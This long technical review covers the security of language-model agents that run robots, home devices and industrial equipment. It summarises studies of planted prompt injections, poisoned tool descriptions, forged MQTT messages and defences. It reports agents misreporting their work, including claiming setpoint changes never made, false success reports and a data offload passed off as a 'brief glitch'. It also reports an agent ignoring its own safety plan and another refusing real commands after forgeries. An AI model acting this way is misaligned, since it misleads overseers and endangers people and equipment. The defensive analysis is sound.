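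In earlier attacks on robots, the attacker usually gave the orders directly. The best known is RoboPAIR, an automated search for prompts that get a robot's language model to accept harmful requests, which worked on both simulated and real robots. Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, explain that this is harder than misusing a chatbot because the model has to produce commands that the robot can execute. But a filter that checks only the wording can't catch every dangerous command, since an otherwise harmless command to move forward can be disastrous at the edge of a cliff.

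### From one robot to another

When one language model directs several robots, text planted near one of them can change what the others do. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, tested this in a simulated kitchen with GPT-4o-mini, a small older model. The task was to put bread, lettuce and a tomato in the fridge, while the attacker wanted a mug and an egg broken. The researchers added the attack text either to the task or to a robot's observations, as though the robot had read a notice on the counter. A robot using a real camera would sometimes misread text, so they regard the attack success rates they measured as an upper bound.

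The first test used one robot and five kinds of text, with ten runs for each kind. Without an attack, the robot put 77% of the items in the fridge.

| Kind of text | Attacker's actions completed | Items put in the fridge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain request | 35% | 73% |
| Imitation of a system override | 50% | 0% |
| False contamination notice | 65% | 37% |
| False report of a broken fridge | 10% | 0% |
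| Text in the format of robot commands | 65% | 50% |

The false override diverted the robot at once, but often before it had found both objects. The false report about the fridge suggested a different place for the food, but the robot rarely managed to put it there either. The robot stopped being useful, which might be enough for someone attacking a factory.

A plain request worked more often in the task (50%) than in the observations (20%), so the model treated the two somewhat differently. The difference was ten percentage points or less for the override, the contamination notice and the command format. Attacks with more steps were harder to carry out through observations. When the goal was to put a knife in the microwave, which takes four steps in order, the average success rate for those three kinds of text fell from 63% to 15% in the observations. It fell only from 57% to 45% in the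 task, because the part of the system that makes the plan also received the attack.

Next the researchers placed the contamination notice in the observations of one of two robots, Alice and Bob. A single call to the model contained both robots' observations and produced both robots' actions, with Alice first. When Alice received the notice, Bob carried out some of the attacker's actions in all five runs, although Bob's own observations did not contain it. When Bob received it, Alice never carried out any of the attacker's actions. With three robots, the attack again spread from the first robot to the later ones but not from the last to the earlier ones.

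The researchers' explanation is that the model has already chosen Alice's action before it reaches the text in Bob's observations. That can't be quite right, because a language model reads the whole prompt before it writes anything. The order may still matter for some other reason, but finding it would require a test that swaps the robots' names and positions. The samples are also small. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Alice, Bob joined in three runs out of five instead of all five.

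When only Alice received the notice, Bob performed an average of 2.0 of the harmful actions per run and Alice 0.6, so someone monitoring the robots would probably blame the wrong one. In 13 of the 30 multi-robot runs with an attack in this part of the study, the team also finished its proper task, so anyone checking only whether the food was in the fridge would have counted those runs as successes.

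### Speech and other sound

Voice assistants were vulnerable to false commands long before they used language models. In 2017, the DolphinAttack experiments sent voice commands by ultrasound, which people can't hear but many microphones pick up. Two years later, the Light Commands experiments used a laser beam to make microphones register speech that nobody had spoken. Both attacks exploited the microphone hardware and the fact that the assistants accepted commands in almost any voice.

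An assistant that uses a language model must also decide whether a sentence it hears is meant for it. The sentence might come from a television, or from one resident talking to another. *PromptShield Home* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) recorded 17 scenes of this kind. In 14 of them, the assistant should have done nothing or asked the user. The other three called for action. Two were genuine commands, and one was a real fall that should have triggered an alert.

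The researchers assumed that simple detectors, which react to a wake word or a body position, would have acted in all 17 scenes. Most language-model set-ups acted in at most one of the 14 scenes where they should not have, but no single model responded to any of the three that needed action. Only one combination of models responded to one of those three, and every set-up missed the fall. A program that always refuses would get 14 of the 17 scenes right (82%), which equals the best result in the experiment.

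Giving the vision model a transcript of the speech raised its wrong actions to four out of 14. The researchers blame errors in the transcripts. Another possible reason is that a transcript leaves out useful clues, such as whether a voice came from a person in the room or a loudspeaker. Since the experiment used only 17 scenes and fairly small open models, it is weak evidence of how often a current assistant would make these mistakes. It does show why a test has to include genuine commands, since an assistant that ignores everyone would otherwise look perfectly safe.

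### False readings

An attacker can also mislead an agent without giving it any instruction. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, describes how false laser reflections can hide an obstacle and false satellite signals can shift a vehicle's apparent position. Similarly, *MCP-DPT* (2026) describes how agents accept altered replies from tool servers as long as the format is valid, and then make wrong decisions.

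Suppose the tank holds 1.50 m of water, but a malicious tool server reports 1.20 m to the agent. The agent's target is 1.50 m, so it concludes that 30 cm are missing and proposes a setpoint of 1.80 m. The controller has a correct reading from its own sensor and adds 600 litres to reach that setpoint. If the reported level stays at 1.20 m, the agent may raise the setpoint again, perhaps as far as the permitted limit of 2.5 m. That limit keeps the water below the rim if something enforces it.

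If the attacker falsifies the sensor, the controller also acts on the false reading. A reading stuck at 1.42 m would keep the inlet valve open until the tank overflowed, even if the agent did nothing. A prompt-injection filter can't help in either case, because "1.20" is an ordinary reading. A better check is to compare the level reading with an independent measurement. If a flow meter records 600 litres going in and none coming out, the level should have risen by 30 cm. This works only if the flow reading reaches the agent by a route that the attacker doesn't control. The success rates for hidden instructions don't measure how often a model would notice such a discrepancy.

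### Defences inside the model

Filters remove suspicious text before the model acts on it. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner from the usual recommendations for checking tool descriptions. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios, but also 9 of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2%). At that rate, a building with 1,000 device functions would produce about 70 false alarms.

Samarakoon and colleagues compared three defences against their printed notes. The percentages show how often the attacks still worked.

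| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Warning in the prompt to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Second call to the same model to check the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Software that covers all text in the image | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Covering the text is the surest method, but the robot then can't read a medicine label or a warning sign. The warning in the prompt leaves the text visible, but when the command explained the sorting rule, GPT-4o still obeyed two of the notes every time.

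Training seems to have brought the largest improvement. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, all deliberate resistance came from the models. Claude Opus 4.8 complied with only 8 of 530 attacks and explicitly refused 223, citing the poisoned description. However, Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified the text as a prompt injection and still made the harmful call.

Even a very low success rate leaves some risk if attempts are easy to repeat. If each attempt had an independent 0.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 33%. Real attempts aren't independent, because a text that fails once will probably fail again on the same model. But a determined attacker would change the text after each failure, which a fixed set of 45 scenarios doesn't test.

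A third approach separates planning from untrusted data. Chang and colleagues divide the work among three models: one lists the instructions visible in the scene, another decides whether to follow them or the user, and a third makes the plan. With this arrangement, GPT-5 followed 97.0% of the useful notices, up from 3.7%, and still followed none of the misleading ones. The small DeepSeek-VL-7B followed only 38.0% of the useful notices in the same arrangement.

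Using only half of this defence can be worse than using none. When Chang and colleagues used only the model that lists instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed 36.0% of the misleading notices, compared with 5.5% without any defence. The list probably made the planted instructions look like ordinary text input. Even the full version has to judge a sign by its plausibility, since a photograph rarely shows who put it up. A forged notice that a machine is out of service is plausible, so I expect many such notices to get through.

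Nagaraja and colleagues tried a simpler separation, giving each robot its own call to the model. When the notice appeared in Alice's observations, Bob no longer took harmful actions in any of the five runs. Alice still followed the notice, and the robots together completed 50% of the attacker's actions, down from 90%. The robots also still shared a memory. After 11 other texts failed to make Bob act, the researchers wrote one that presented breaking the egg as a way to protect the food he was carrying. It reached him through the shared memory, and in one of five runs he broke the egg after finishing his own task.

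Nassi and colleagues suggest planning each request twice, with and without the outside data, and checking with the user when the two plans differ. This suits a request to read out the calendar, which should never open a window, but it suits the tank less well because a new level reading is supposed to change the plan.

A stricter design would fix the sequence of tool calls before the agent reads any outside data. The tank's agent could commit to reading the level and then proposing a setpoint, so hidden text could not add a call to unlock a door. But the setpoint would still depend on the reading, and a false reading would lead the agent to propose a wrong value. A gateway or controller outside the model would then have to reject it.

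## Mistakes agents make with devices when nobody is attacking

An agent can send a wrong command even when every reading is accurate and nobody has planted any text. Some of these errors do little harm. If the model invents a `drain` command for a tank that doesn't have one, the tool server rejects the call. The main danger then is the agent carrying on as if the tank were empty. Joo and Kim's agent similarly reported setpoint changes it had never made.

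Mistakes that produce valid commands are worse than those that produce invalid ones. If an operator asks for 2 feet of water (0.61 m) and the agent sends the number 2, the tank fills to 2 m, which is within its permitted range but about 2,800 litres too much. On a site with two tanks, the agent can send a correct setpoint to the wrong one. It can also act on an old reading. Suppose the log shows nobody inside the empty tank at 9:00, and a worker climbs in at 9:05. The agent may still start filling the tank at 9:10 because its prompt contains the 9:00 entry.

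### A limit missing from the tools

Sometimes an agent pursues its target past a limit that nobody has given it. An experimental physicist tested this on real equipment in the post *I Gave Claude a Laser*. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, controlled the power supply of a cheap laser diode and read its light output from a meter. The diode had no data sheet. It began to lase at roughly 12 mA, but the tool description allowed the power supply's full range of 0 to 5 A. If a model had meant 5 mA but sent the number 5, it would have requested about 400 times the threshold current, and a range check would have accepted the request.

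The model did well when it had a clear target. It came within 1.3% of a requested 5 mW output in all three runs. The physicist then asked it to estimate the lasing threshold without letting the diode lase. It usually began with large steps to find the approximate region, and these took it past the threshold. A warning about eye injuries did not change this. After a sterner warning in capitals, the diode stayed dark, but only because the model had left the voltage at zero. The model raised the current setting to 2.2 A without checking why the light reading never changed.

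In six runs, the model first had to write a safety plan, and it wrote sensible plans but followed none of them. One plan called for starting at zero current and treating an output of several milliwatts as a sign of lasing, but the model then jumped to 50 mA, measured 10.3 mW and continued to 5 A.

Only one run really succeeded. Its prompt gave the usual threshold range and the correct voltage, asked for a cautious lower bound and defined anything above 0.5 mW as lasing. The model raised the current in steps of 1 mA or less and stopped at 11.8 mA. The physicist concludes that concrete numbers work better than warnings, but only one success supports this, and another prompt with the 0.5 mW limit led to three violations in one run. Newer models may be more careful, but they would still need to know the diode's limit, and whoever writes it into the prompt must already know roughly what the experiment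 is meant to find.

Besides the irrigation mission, the drone study by Iannoli and colleagues had its six models direct drones to cover an area and fly in formation. Without planning tools and checks during the run, the models were unreliable even at simple tasks. A tool that calculated the drones' positions improved most models' results on the coverage mission. Models that used more tokens were not more successful.

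The checks added reminders to the prompt, for instance when a model was about to finish with part of the mission undone. This made the drones more reliable overall, but a model could still ignore the reminders because they were only text. In the laser experiment, a model ignored text it had written itself.

### An acknowledged command is not a completed one

Suppose the agent again raises the tank's setpoint from 1.5 m to 1.6 m, which takes 200 litres. If the inlet valve lets in 100 litres a minute, filling should take two minutes. Several things have to happen in order:

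1. The tool server passes on the message and acknowledges it.
2. The controller stores the new setpoint.
3. The controller switches on the output that opens the valve.
4. The valve opens.
5. Water flows in, and the level rises by 5 cm a minute.

Any step can succeed while the next one fails. A rusted valve can stay shut after the controller switches on its output, and a working valve can open onto an empty supply pipe. Reading the setpoint back, as the agent does in Jimenez's test home, confirms only the second step. A switch on the valve can confirm the fourth. To confirm the fifth, the agent needs a level or flow reading taken after the command. Even a fresh level reading can be misleading. If someone is drawing 100 litres a minute from the tank, the level stays at 1.5 m even though the valve is working.

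When an agent can't tell whether an action worked, it can safely repeat an idempotent one, such as proposing a setpoint. Repeating other actions can be dangerous. For example, an agent may command a pump to add one dose of disinfectant to a water tank and never receive the reply. If no sensor measures the disinfectant, the agent may double the dose by repeating the command or leave the water untreated by not repeating it.

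*ADF-EA* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves that even a cleverer agent couldn't escape this dilemma. The proof compares two histories that give the agent exactly the same information. In the first, the dose went in, and in the second, it didn't. To be sure of treating the water in the second history, the agent must repeat the command at some point. But it can't tell the histories apart, so it would also repeat the command in the first and double the dose. An agent therefore can't guarantee all three: that it never falsely reports success, that it never doses twice, and that the water always gets its dose.

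The proof assumes that the device cannot recognise duplicates or undo the action. One solution is to number each command and have the pump ignore any command whose number it has already processed. Another is to install a sensor. Without either, the agent should stop and tell someone that it doesn't know.

### Contracts for actions and their effects

Li and colleagues work at Huawei, the Chinese technology company. Their system sits between the agent and its devices and keeps a record of what has happened, which the agent cannot erase by changing its plan. For each capability *c*, such as opening a cabinet, it uses a contract with four parts:

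*C*_c = (*I*_c, *E*_c, *V*_c, *R*_c).

*I* contains the conditions for using the capability, *E* the intended effects, *V* the evidence that would show those effects occurred, and *R* the rules for recovering from a failure or interruption. In a simulated heating task, for example, the intended effect is a temperature between 79 and 81 °C. The evidence must be three consecutive readings from a sensor separate from the heater, none older than 20 simulated seconds, rather than the heater's own acknowledgement.

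The paper's main example is a household task: pick up an object, open a cabinet, put the object inside and close the cabinet. A second request to open the cabinet can mean different things, depending on what happened before.

- If the first attempt failed and a reading confirms that the cabinet is still closed, the request is a retry. The system allows it if the contract does and the agent has retries left.
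- If the cabinet was open but something has since closed it, the request is a repair. The agent needs an open cabinet for the next step, so the system lets it reopen the door without using up a retry.
- If the cabinet is still open, the request is redundant and the system rejects it.

If an agent tries to put an object in a cabinet and no reading shows whether it succeeded, the object may already be there, and a second attempt could duplicate the work. The system lets the agent look again or stop, but it rejects another attempt until a reading confirms that the first one failed.

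The agent can't simply declare the task finished either. The system accepts completion at time *t* only if

(∀*g* ∈ *G*: Covered(*g*, *P*ₜ)) ∧ *U*ₜ = ∅ ∧ TerminalPolicyOK(*S*ₜ).

This means that every goal *g* in the task *G* has valid evidence among the verified results *P*ₜ, and that the list *U*ₜ of unresolved matters is empty. The last term requires that, in the system's full state *S*ₜ, no action still under way could spoil the result.

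### How well the contracts worked

Huawei's main test covered 17 combinations of requests and faults on three small simulated tasks. The faults included missing or outdated evidence, readings from the wrong object and ambiguous replies. The system was supposed to finish the task in 14 of the combinations and stop in the other three. The requests came from a fixed list, so the test didn't involve a language model.

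The researchers compared ADF-EA with three alternatives. ToolGate checks conditions before and after each call, Verified Tool Calls (VTC) checks the result before retrying, and Direct simply forwards every request. The researchers rebuilt ToolGate and VTC from their published algorithms.

| Result | ADF-EA | ToolGate | VTC | Direct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks completed with valid evidence (of 14) | 14 | 9 | 12 | 11 |
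| The same, with no forbidden command on the way | 14 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Forbidden commands sent to devices | 0 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Improper repeats among them | 0 | 7 | 11 | 10 |
| Safe stops (of 3) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Times the software read the device state | 199 | 38 | 22 | 22 |

VTC reached the physical goal in all 14 completion cases and Direct in 13, so the final states alone would show little difference. ADF-EA stood out because it reached the goal without improper repeats. Such repeats matter a great deal when the action is dispensing a dose of disinfectant, but hardly at all when it is flipping a light switch.

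The perfect score calls for some caution because Huawei chose the faults, and many of them correspond directly to rules in its own system. The simulator also represents the world only as facts that are either true or false, whereas a real valve can be half open. When the researchers froze the contracts and tried six new tasks without faults, ADF-EA failed one that all three alternatives completed. The task required a fact to stay false, but the software still required an action to make it false.

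Tests with live models gave similar results. In a simulated task with a light, a door and a lock, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 MAX each finished all nine feasible runs, with or without ADF-EA. Each model falsely reported success in 6 of 18 runs without ADF-EA, but in no valid run with it. ADF-EA increased DeepSeek's model calls from 89 to 118, partly because DeepSeek kept proposing actions that the system rejected.

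Li and colleagues also ran the cabinet task in a simulated home, using cabinets and a box. In all three runs where something closed the container before the agent could put the object in, the agent reopened it and finished the task. In three other runs, the object went in but the evidence of this was missing. The system blocked all four attempts to place it again, and the agents eventually gave up, leaving the container open. This caution left the task unfinished when only one step remained.

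All of these domains are simulated. The guarantees also depend on reliable sensors and correct contracts, which people wrote by hand. If the tank's contract used the switch on the inlet valve as evidence that the tank was filling, the system would report success even when the supply pipe was empty.

### Pilots on real laboratory equipment

The pilots for the Model Hardware Standard, Anthropic's driver standard for devices, included real equipment. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) describes the most thorough pilot. QuEra's quantum computers use lasers that must hold an exact frequency. After a disturbance, a laser can settle at the wrong frequency and still appear locked, so the lock signal alone, like a device's acknowledgement of a command, doesn't prove that the device is in the right state.

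Claude wrote a recovery program by testing ideas on a test laser while QuEra's staff reviewed its work. The program reports success only when the lock signal is good and a separate measurement confirms the wavelength. QuEra triggered seven kinds of disturbance 100 times each, and the program recovered the laser in 695 of the 700 trials (99.3%). It did not report any of the five failures as a success. The laser also slipped 43 times on its own during the pilot, and the program recovered it every time. The hardest cases took 10 to 14 seconds, compared with 5 to 10 minutes for a human expert.

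Anthropic gives the same 99.3%. *Model Hardware Standard*, a summary of the partners' accounts by the Italian IT firm noze, adds that QuEra's earlier script worked only 58% of the time. noze says four specialists spent several months on that script, while QuEra says two to three weeks. The difference affects how much labour the agent saved, but not how well the new program works. According to noze, Claude couldn't diagnose faults in the physical hardware, and some experiments sat idle all night while it waited for a person to approve a slightly risky step.

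At Carnegie Mellon University, an agent ran a pipetting machine, a plate reader and a robotic arm. Experiments ran about three times faster, according to Anthropic's summary of the pilot. noze also reports a safety test with six induced faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. The system blocked the run before any device moved all six times. The result is encouraging, but the test was very small. Checks that missed 30% of faults would still catch six out of six about 12% of the time (0.7⁶). All six faults could also be detected before the run started, which is easier than noticing a plate that slips halfway through.

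Genentech, a biotechnology company, had Claude adjust the speed of a pipetting machine. Claude recovered by itself when the machine failed to pick up a tip. But when bubbles in a protein solution caused errors, it tried again in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. Anthropic confirms that researchers had to explain that the errors were physical failures, not software bugs. According to noze, Claude then moved to clean wells and mixed less for the rest of the run.

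A contract like Huawei's might not have prevented this. The first attempt had clearly failed, so a rule that permits retries after confirmed failures would have allowed another. To prevent the retry, whoever wrote the contract would have had to know that retrying makes bubbles worse.

### Letting the agent write a script and leave

The program that now recovers QuEra's laser is a fixed script that runs without a language model, so instructions planted in a log can't redirect it. Engineers can read the script and test the same version hundreds of times, and it responds in seconds.

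A fixed script can still react to events. According to noze, Claude's version reads the instruments and chooses among several recovery procedures, whereas the older one always ran the same sequence. But a script can handle only the kinds of failure that its author anticipated, whether the author is an agent or a person. Iannoli and colleagues chose live tool calls for their drones because code generated at the start of a mission can't account for everything that happens later. Scripts seem better for a narrow task that recurs often, such as refilling the tank, and live agents for tasks that change from day to day.

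noze considers agent-written scripts the common pattern in all the pilots, which overstates it. The agent at Carnegie Mellon looked at a poor first result, discarded the plate and repeated the experiment with a lower concentration. QuEra still keeps the model involved when it tunes the laser's 12 feedback settings. In that work the agent made about 12,500 trial evaluations, and the set-up reversed every change that made the laser lose its lock. Such trial and error is acceptable where a bad setting costs a few seconds. It would be a poor way to learn how full a chemical tank can get.

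A script is therefore most dangerous while the agent is developing it by experimenting on the machine, and during its first real run. To reduce this danger, a quantum laboratory at the University of Maryland filters the commands sent to its equipment. Every command needs an authorisation that is valid only for its exact contents, so the agent can't get one script approved and then run another. For highly sensitive actions, a person can issue the authorisation. Otherwise, software can run the script on a simulation of the hardware and check each operation against preset limits. This catches only the problems that the simulation models. If the tank's inlet valve always opens in the simulation, a script that never checks the water level will pass.

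## Message brokers, device credentials and recordings that leave the site

So far, the tank's agent has sent its proposals straight to the tank's address. Many home devices and some factory machines instead communicate through a message broker, a server that passes messages between programs. If the broker's permissions are too broad, one customer can read data from thousands of other people's homes, and the broker delivers forged commands to devices as it does real ones.

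### Publish and subscribe

The usual protocol is MQTT, which dates from 1999. A program publishes a message under a topic, such as `site/tank1/level`, and the broker forwards it to every program that has subscribed to that topic. Publishers and subscribers don't need each other's addresses. In a subscription, the wildcard `+` stands for any one level of the topic, so `site/+/level` covers every tank. The wildcard `#` stands for everything below that point, so a program that subscribes to `#` alone requests nearly every message the broker handles.

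OASIS's *MQTT Version 5.0* (2019) defines three delivery guarantees: at most once, at least once and exactly once. Under "at least once", a message can arrive twice, which is harmless for a liquid-level reading but not for a command to release a dose of disinfectant. The standard's security chapter is only guidance, so software can comply with the standard without following that chapter.

Brokers can require passwords, encrypt connections with TLS and limit each client to certain topics, but many do none of this. *Large-Scale Security Analysis of Real-World Backend Deployments Speaking IoT-Focused Protocols* (Tagliaro, Komsic and colleagues, 2024) examined 337,464 servers on the public internet that used MQTT or one of two similar protocols. It found that 9.44% exposed information, and that only 0.16% of those using MQTT or XMPP had TLS. These figures are a few years old and don't cover brokers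 inside homes, but local brokers can also lack these protections. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-49186* (2026), the broker in an Acer 5G router let any client read every topic or publish control commands.

Sousa, Venâncio and colleagues (2026), in *Security Analysis of a Communication Protocol*, attacked a simulated home whose message broker was unprotected. An anonymous client could read the temperature and whether the door was open, which over time would show when the house was empty. An attacker on the network changed a reading of 24.56 °C to 999.9 °C. When 3,000 clients flooded the broker, the delay rose from 6–8 milliseconds to over a minute.

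Agents use these brokers because the devices they control already do. *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as inheriting MQTT from those devices. MQTT, which once carried mostly sensor readings, then also carries commands and the tasks that agents give each other.

### Cloud, local and mixed deployments

Zhan and colleagues distinguish three ways to deploy agents in a home, which differ in who receives the household's data and where an attacker can get in.

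| Deployment | Data that leaves the home | Main weaknesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud: the agent runs in a data centre | Readings, commands and the agent's working context | One breach or faulty permission can expose many homes |
| Local: agents, models and broker run in the home | None in normal operation | Every machine is a possible way in, no central point enforces the rules, and small machines can't run every safety check |
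| Mixed: devices and broker are local, but the model is in the cloud | Whatever the agent puts in its prompts | Those of both other types |

The researchers call their test home local, but by their definitions it is closer to a mixed deployment because all three models they list run in the cloud.

### A home with three agents

The home had one agent on each of three machines, and the researchers used it every day.

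| Machine | Role | Model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mac mini M4 | Coordinates the agents and hosts the broker | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Moto G35 phone | Mobile agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Intel NUC mini-PC | Connects the agents to the home's devices | GPT-5.2 |

The agents ran on the open-source program OpenClaw. They controlled five lights, three switches, a camera, two motion sensors, a speaker and a microphone. An encrypted private network linked the machines, and the broker was not open to the internet.

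The researchers timed 150 commands from publication to the confirmed change in the device. Home Assistant, an open-source home-control program, handled the last three stages.

| Stage | Mean | 95th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent publishes the command to the broker | 36.4 ms | 38 ms |
| Home Assistant reads the device's state | 28.6 ms | 31 ms |
| Home Assistant operates the device | 27.6 ms | 64 ms |
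| Home Assistant confirms the change | 24.1 ms | 31 ms |
| Whole sequence | 116.7 ms | 152 ms |

Zhan and colleagues conclude that a safety monitor could intercept a command to a door lock, which they say takes about 500 ms to move. If the monitor detects the command only at the confirmation, it has 500 − 117 = 383 ms left. Its own command to reverse the lock needs about 65 ms for the first two stages, which leaves roughly 300 ms to choose a response. That is plenty of time to apply a fixed rule, such as never unlocking the door at night, but too little for a person or for a language model, which takes 1 to 5 seconds per step (Zhan, Zhang and Haddadi, 2026, in *Poster*).

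A solid-state relay, an electronic switch without moving parts, switches in less than 5 ms, so a heater connected to one would be on long before the confirmation arrived. The only way to stop that command is to check it before it reaches the relay.

However, the researchers timed only lights. They assumed the figure for the lock and didn't test whether a monitor could stop a command. A real lock might ignore a second command until its bolt has finished moving. The paper also warns that a forged unlock command takes irreversible effect within 117 ms, which can't be right if the bolt needs 500 ms to move.

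### Forged messages and lost connections

In 100 genuine commands, every message carried the correct sender, time and purpose, but the sender's name was just text that any client could write. In tests, the broker accepted messages with no sender, messages in another agent's name, copies of old messages, and commands published directly to safety-critical topics. An attacker would first need access to the broker, for instance through a stolen phone or a malicious add-on.

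The forgeries also led the coordinating agent to distrust everything that came through the broker. It refused the operator's real commands until someone confirmed them over Telegram, a messaging service. An attacker could therefore disable an agent with forged commands even if the agent recognizes them as fake. A conventional program wouldn't react this way, because it doesn't judge whether its channel is trustworthy.

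The researchers also switched off the phone's Wi-Fi. The phone took 35.7 seconds to reconnect through a USB cable. Restoring the network took nearly all of that time, since MQTT itself reconnects in about 9 ms. An ordinary phone would switch to mobile data, probably faster. During the gap, nobody can monitor the phone's agent or give it orders, and the record of its last action arrives late. If the tank's agent ran on this phone and had just proposed too high a setpoint, about 60 litres would flow in, at 100 litres a minute, before the agent could correct the mistake.

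In another test, the phone's agent received 109 KB of sensor data, more than its local model could process. The agent software passed the job to Anthropic's cloud service without notifying anyone. The agent reported only a "brief glitch", and the MQTT messages looked normal. The researchers noticed the switch in a recording of the phone's network traffic, which showed the phone looking up Anthropic's address. It is unclear which local model they mean, since they list only a cloud model for the phone. The test shows how an outsider could overload an agent to make it send private data out of a home, although the data would go to the cloud provider, not to the outsider.

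Zhan and colleagues also report that no data left the private network during a ten-minute session with 280 device operations. They recorded this traffic only on the mini-PC and excluded the prompts that the agents sent to cloud models. The system also copied the agents' messages to Telegram so a person could follow them. The result therefore doesn't show that everything the agents knew about the household stayed on the private network.

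### Architecture or the model?

The paper's central claim is that deployment architecture determines security more than any defence in the model or prompt. Its experiments can't establish this because they cover a single home with one broker, leave out prompt injection, and test no defences of either kind. Zhan and colleagues argue that a cloud agent with excellent safeguards still sends data out, while a local agent without safeguards doesn't. But that local agent could still obey a note telling it to unlock the door.

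An owner has to deal with both planted instructions and forged messages. The model matters a great deal for planted instructions, and in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests of poisoned tools, it made far more difference than the agent framework. The architecture matters more for forged messages, because training the model cannot prevent another client from publishing a command in the agent's name.

### Who receives the recordings

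Video from a home camera often passes through the manufacturer's servers so that the owner can watch from elsewhere. If an agent uses a cloud model to analyze the video, the model's provider receives it too. Copies may also remain in the agent's memory and logs.

A misled agent can send recordings to anyone it can contact. It could attach a picture to an email or start a video call, as Gemini did in Nassi and colleagues' calendar attack. It is safer not to give the same agent both a camera and tools that can send data to strangers.

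Recordings can also leak without anyone misleading an agent. In February 2026, Sammy Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant to write an app for steering his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a games controller. The app logged in to DJI's broker with his vacuum's token, a digital key, and about 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries responded. Sean Hollister watched the app find 6,700 devices in nine minutes and collect over 100,000 messages, according to his report for The Verge, reposted in Digitpatrox's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*. Azdoufal needed only the serial number of a colleague's vacuum to see that it was cleaning the living room and obtain an accurate floor plan.

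How much Azdoufal could see inside strangers' homes is less clear. DroneXL (2026) reports that he watched their living rooms live, but Hollister reports only that he said he had tested the camera and microphone with a friend. By the time of the demonstration, DJI had blocked access to other owners' cameras. DJI acknowledged a "theoretical potential" for strangers to view live video and said nearly all the activity it found came from researchers testing their own devices, with "a handful of potential exceptions".

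Azdoufal's token was genuine and his own, although Zhan and colleagues cite the breach as a case of compromised credentials. According to DroneXL, DJI's broker didn't restrict topics, so any logged-in client could use a wildcard to subscribe to all of them. New passwords wouldn't have fixed this, and TLS didn't help because it protects messages only on their way to and from the broker, which was sending them to the wrong person. DJI released a fix on 8 February that missed some servers, and a second fix two days later. DJI's *Your Home, Your Data, Your Control* shows that the Romo had already earned several security certificates in 2025.

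Azdoufal found a similar flaw in cameras and baby monitors from Meari, a manufacturer that supplies many brands. PetaPixel's *Anyone Could Have Been Watching Your Kids on Certain Baby Monitors* (2026) puts the number of accessible cameras at 1.1 million. Meari's broker restricted who could publish but not who could subscribe, so any customer could receive alerts from other people's cameras, with links to the images (Beardsley, *Meari MQTT broker missing per-device subscribe ACL*, 2026).

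### Signatures, counters and permissions

Per-topic permissions would have prevented both leaks through the brokers. For the tank, they could look like this:

| Client | May publish to | May subscribe to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Level sensor | `site/tank1/level` | Nothing |
| Agent | `site/tank1/proposal` | `site/tank1/level` |
| Controller | `site/tank1/setpoint` | `site/tank1/level`, `site/tank1/proposal` |

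The agent can't forge a level reading or receive pictures from a camera elsewhere on the site. The broker has to enforce both columns, whereas Meari's enforced only the first. The IETF's *MQTT-TLS Profile of ACE* (2023) defines a standard way for brokers to authorise clients with permission tokens.

Permissions depend on the broker knowing which client is which. Signing lets the receiver check this for itself. A common method, HMAC, computes a short code from the message and a secret key *k*:

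code = HMAC(*k*, topic ‖ *n* ‖ *t* ‖ command),

where ‖ means that the parts follow one another, *n* is a message number and *t* an expiry time. The controller has the same key and repeats the calculation. If someone has changed the proposed level from 1.6 m to 2.5 m, the codes don't match and the controller rejects the message.

A copy of an old message still has a valid code, so each message also needs a number, *n*. The controller stores the highest *n* it has accepted and rejects any message whose number isn't higher. The expiry time protects against a message that an attacker intercepts and delivers late. For example, an order to fill a tank may be safe when it is sent but dangerous after a worker has climbed in. MQTT's "exactly once" setting doesn't replace these checks, because the broker treats an attacker's copy as a new message.

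Each agent needs its own key, because anyone who extracts a shared key can sign messages for every device that uses it. eSecurity Planet's *Over 1 Million Baby Monitors and Security Cameras Exposed Through Meari Flaws* reports that Meari's apps and devices shared their signing keys, and that the company couldn't easily replace them without reinstalling the devices' software. Tagliaro and colleagues describe a simpler case, in which a single password protected the data of all Nexx customers and left more than 40,000 garage doors exposed to strangers.

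Zhan and colleagues recommend separate keys, replay protection and per-topic permissions, but they didn't test them. None of these measures stops a misled agent, because the agent signs harmful commands with its own valid key.

### Limits on outgoing traffic

A router or firewall can restrict each device to a list of permitted outside addresses. Manufacturers can supply this list in a standard file called a Manufacturer Usage Description, but Tagliaro and colleagues wrote in 2024 that these files were not yet in use. In Zhan and colleagues' overload test, blocking the phone from contacting cloud models would have made the agent fail visibly instead of sending the data out.

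Such rules can't distinguish a harmless prompt from a private one if both go to the same provider. They also wouldn't have prevented the Romo breach, because the vacuums were sending their data to DJI's servers as intended. The only sure protection against a leak from the manufacturer's servers is to keep the recordings off them. Engadget's *DJI launches new robot vacuums with an eye toward data privacy* reports that DJI planned a mode that does this for its Romo 2 vacuums in late 2026. The mode cuts the app's internet connection, so owners who use it presumably won't be able to view the camera feed when they are away from home.

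## From a changed controller value to physical damage

A command that reaches a controller changes only a number in its memory. For that change to cause damage, the controller has to act on it, an actuator has to move, and the process has to stay in a harmful state long enough for something to break or spill. An attacker, like a legitimate agent, can fail at any of these steps.

### Why an accepted write may do nothing

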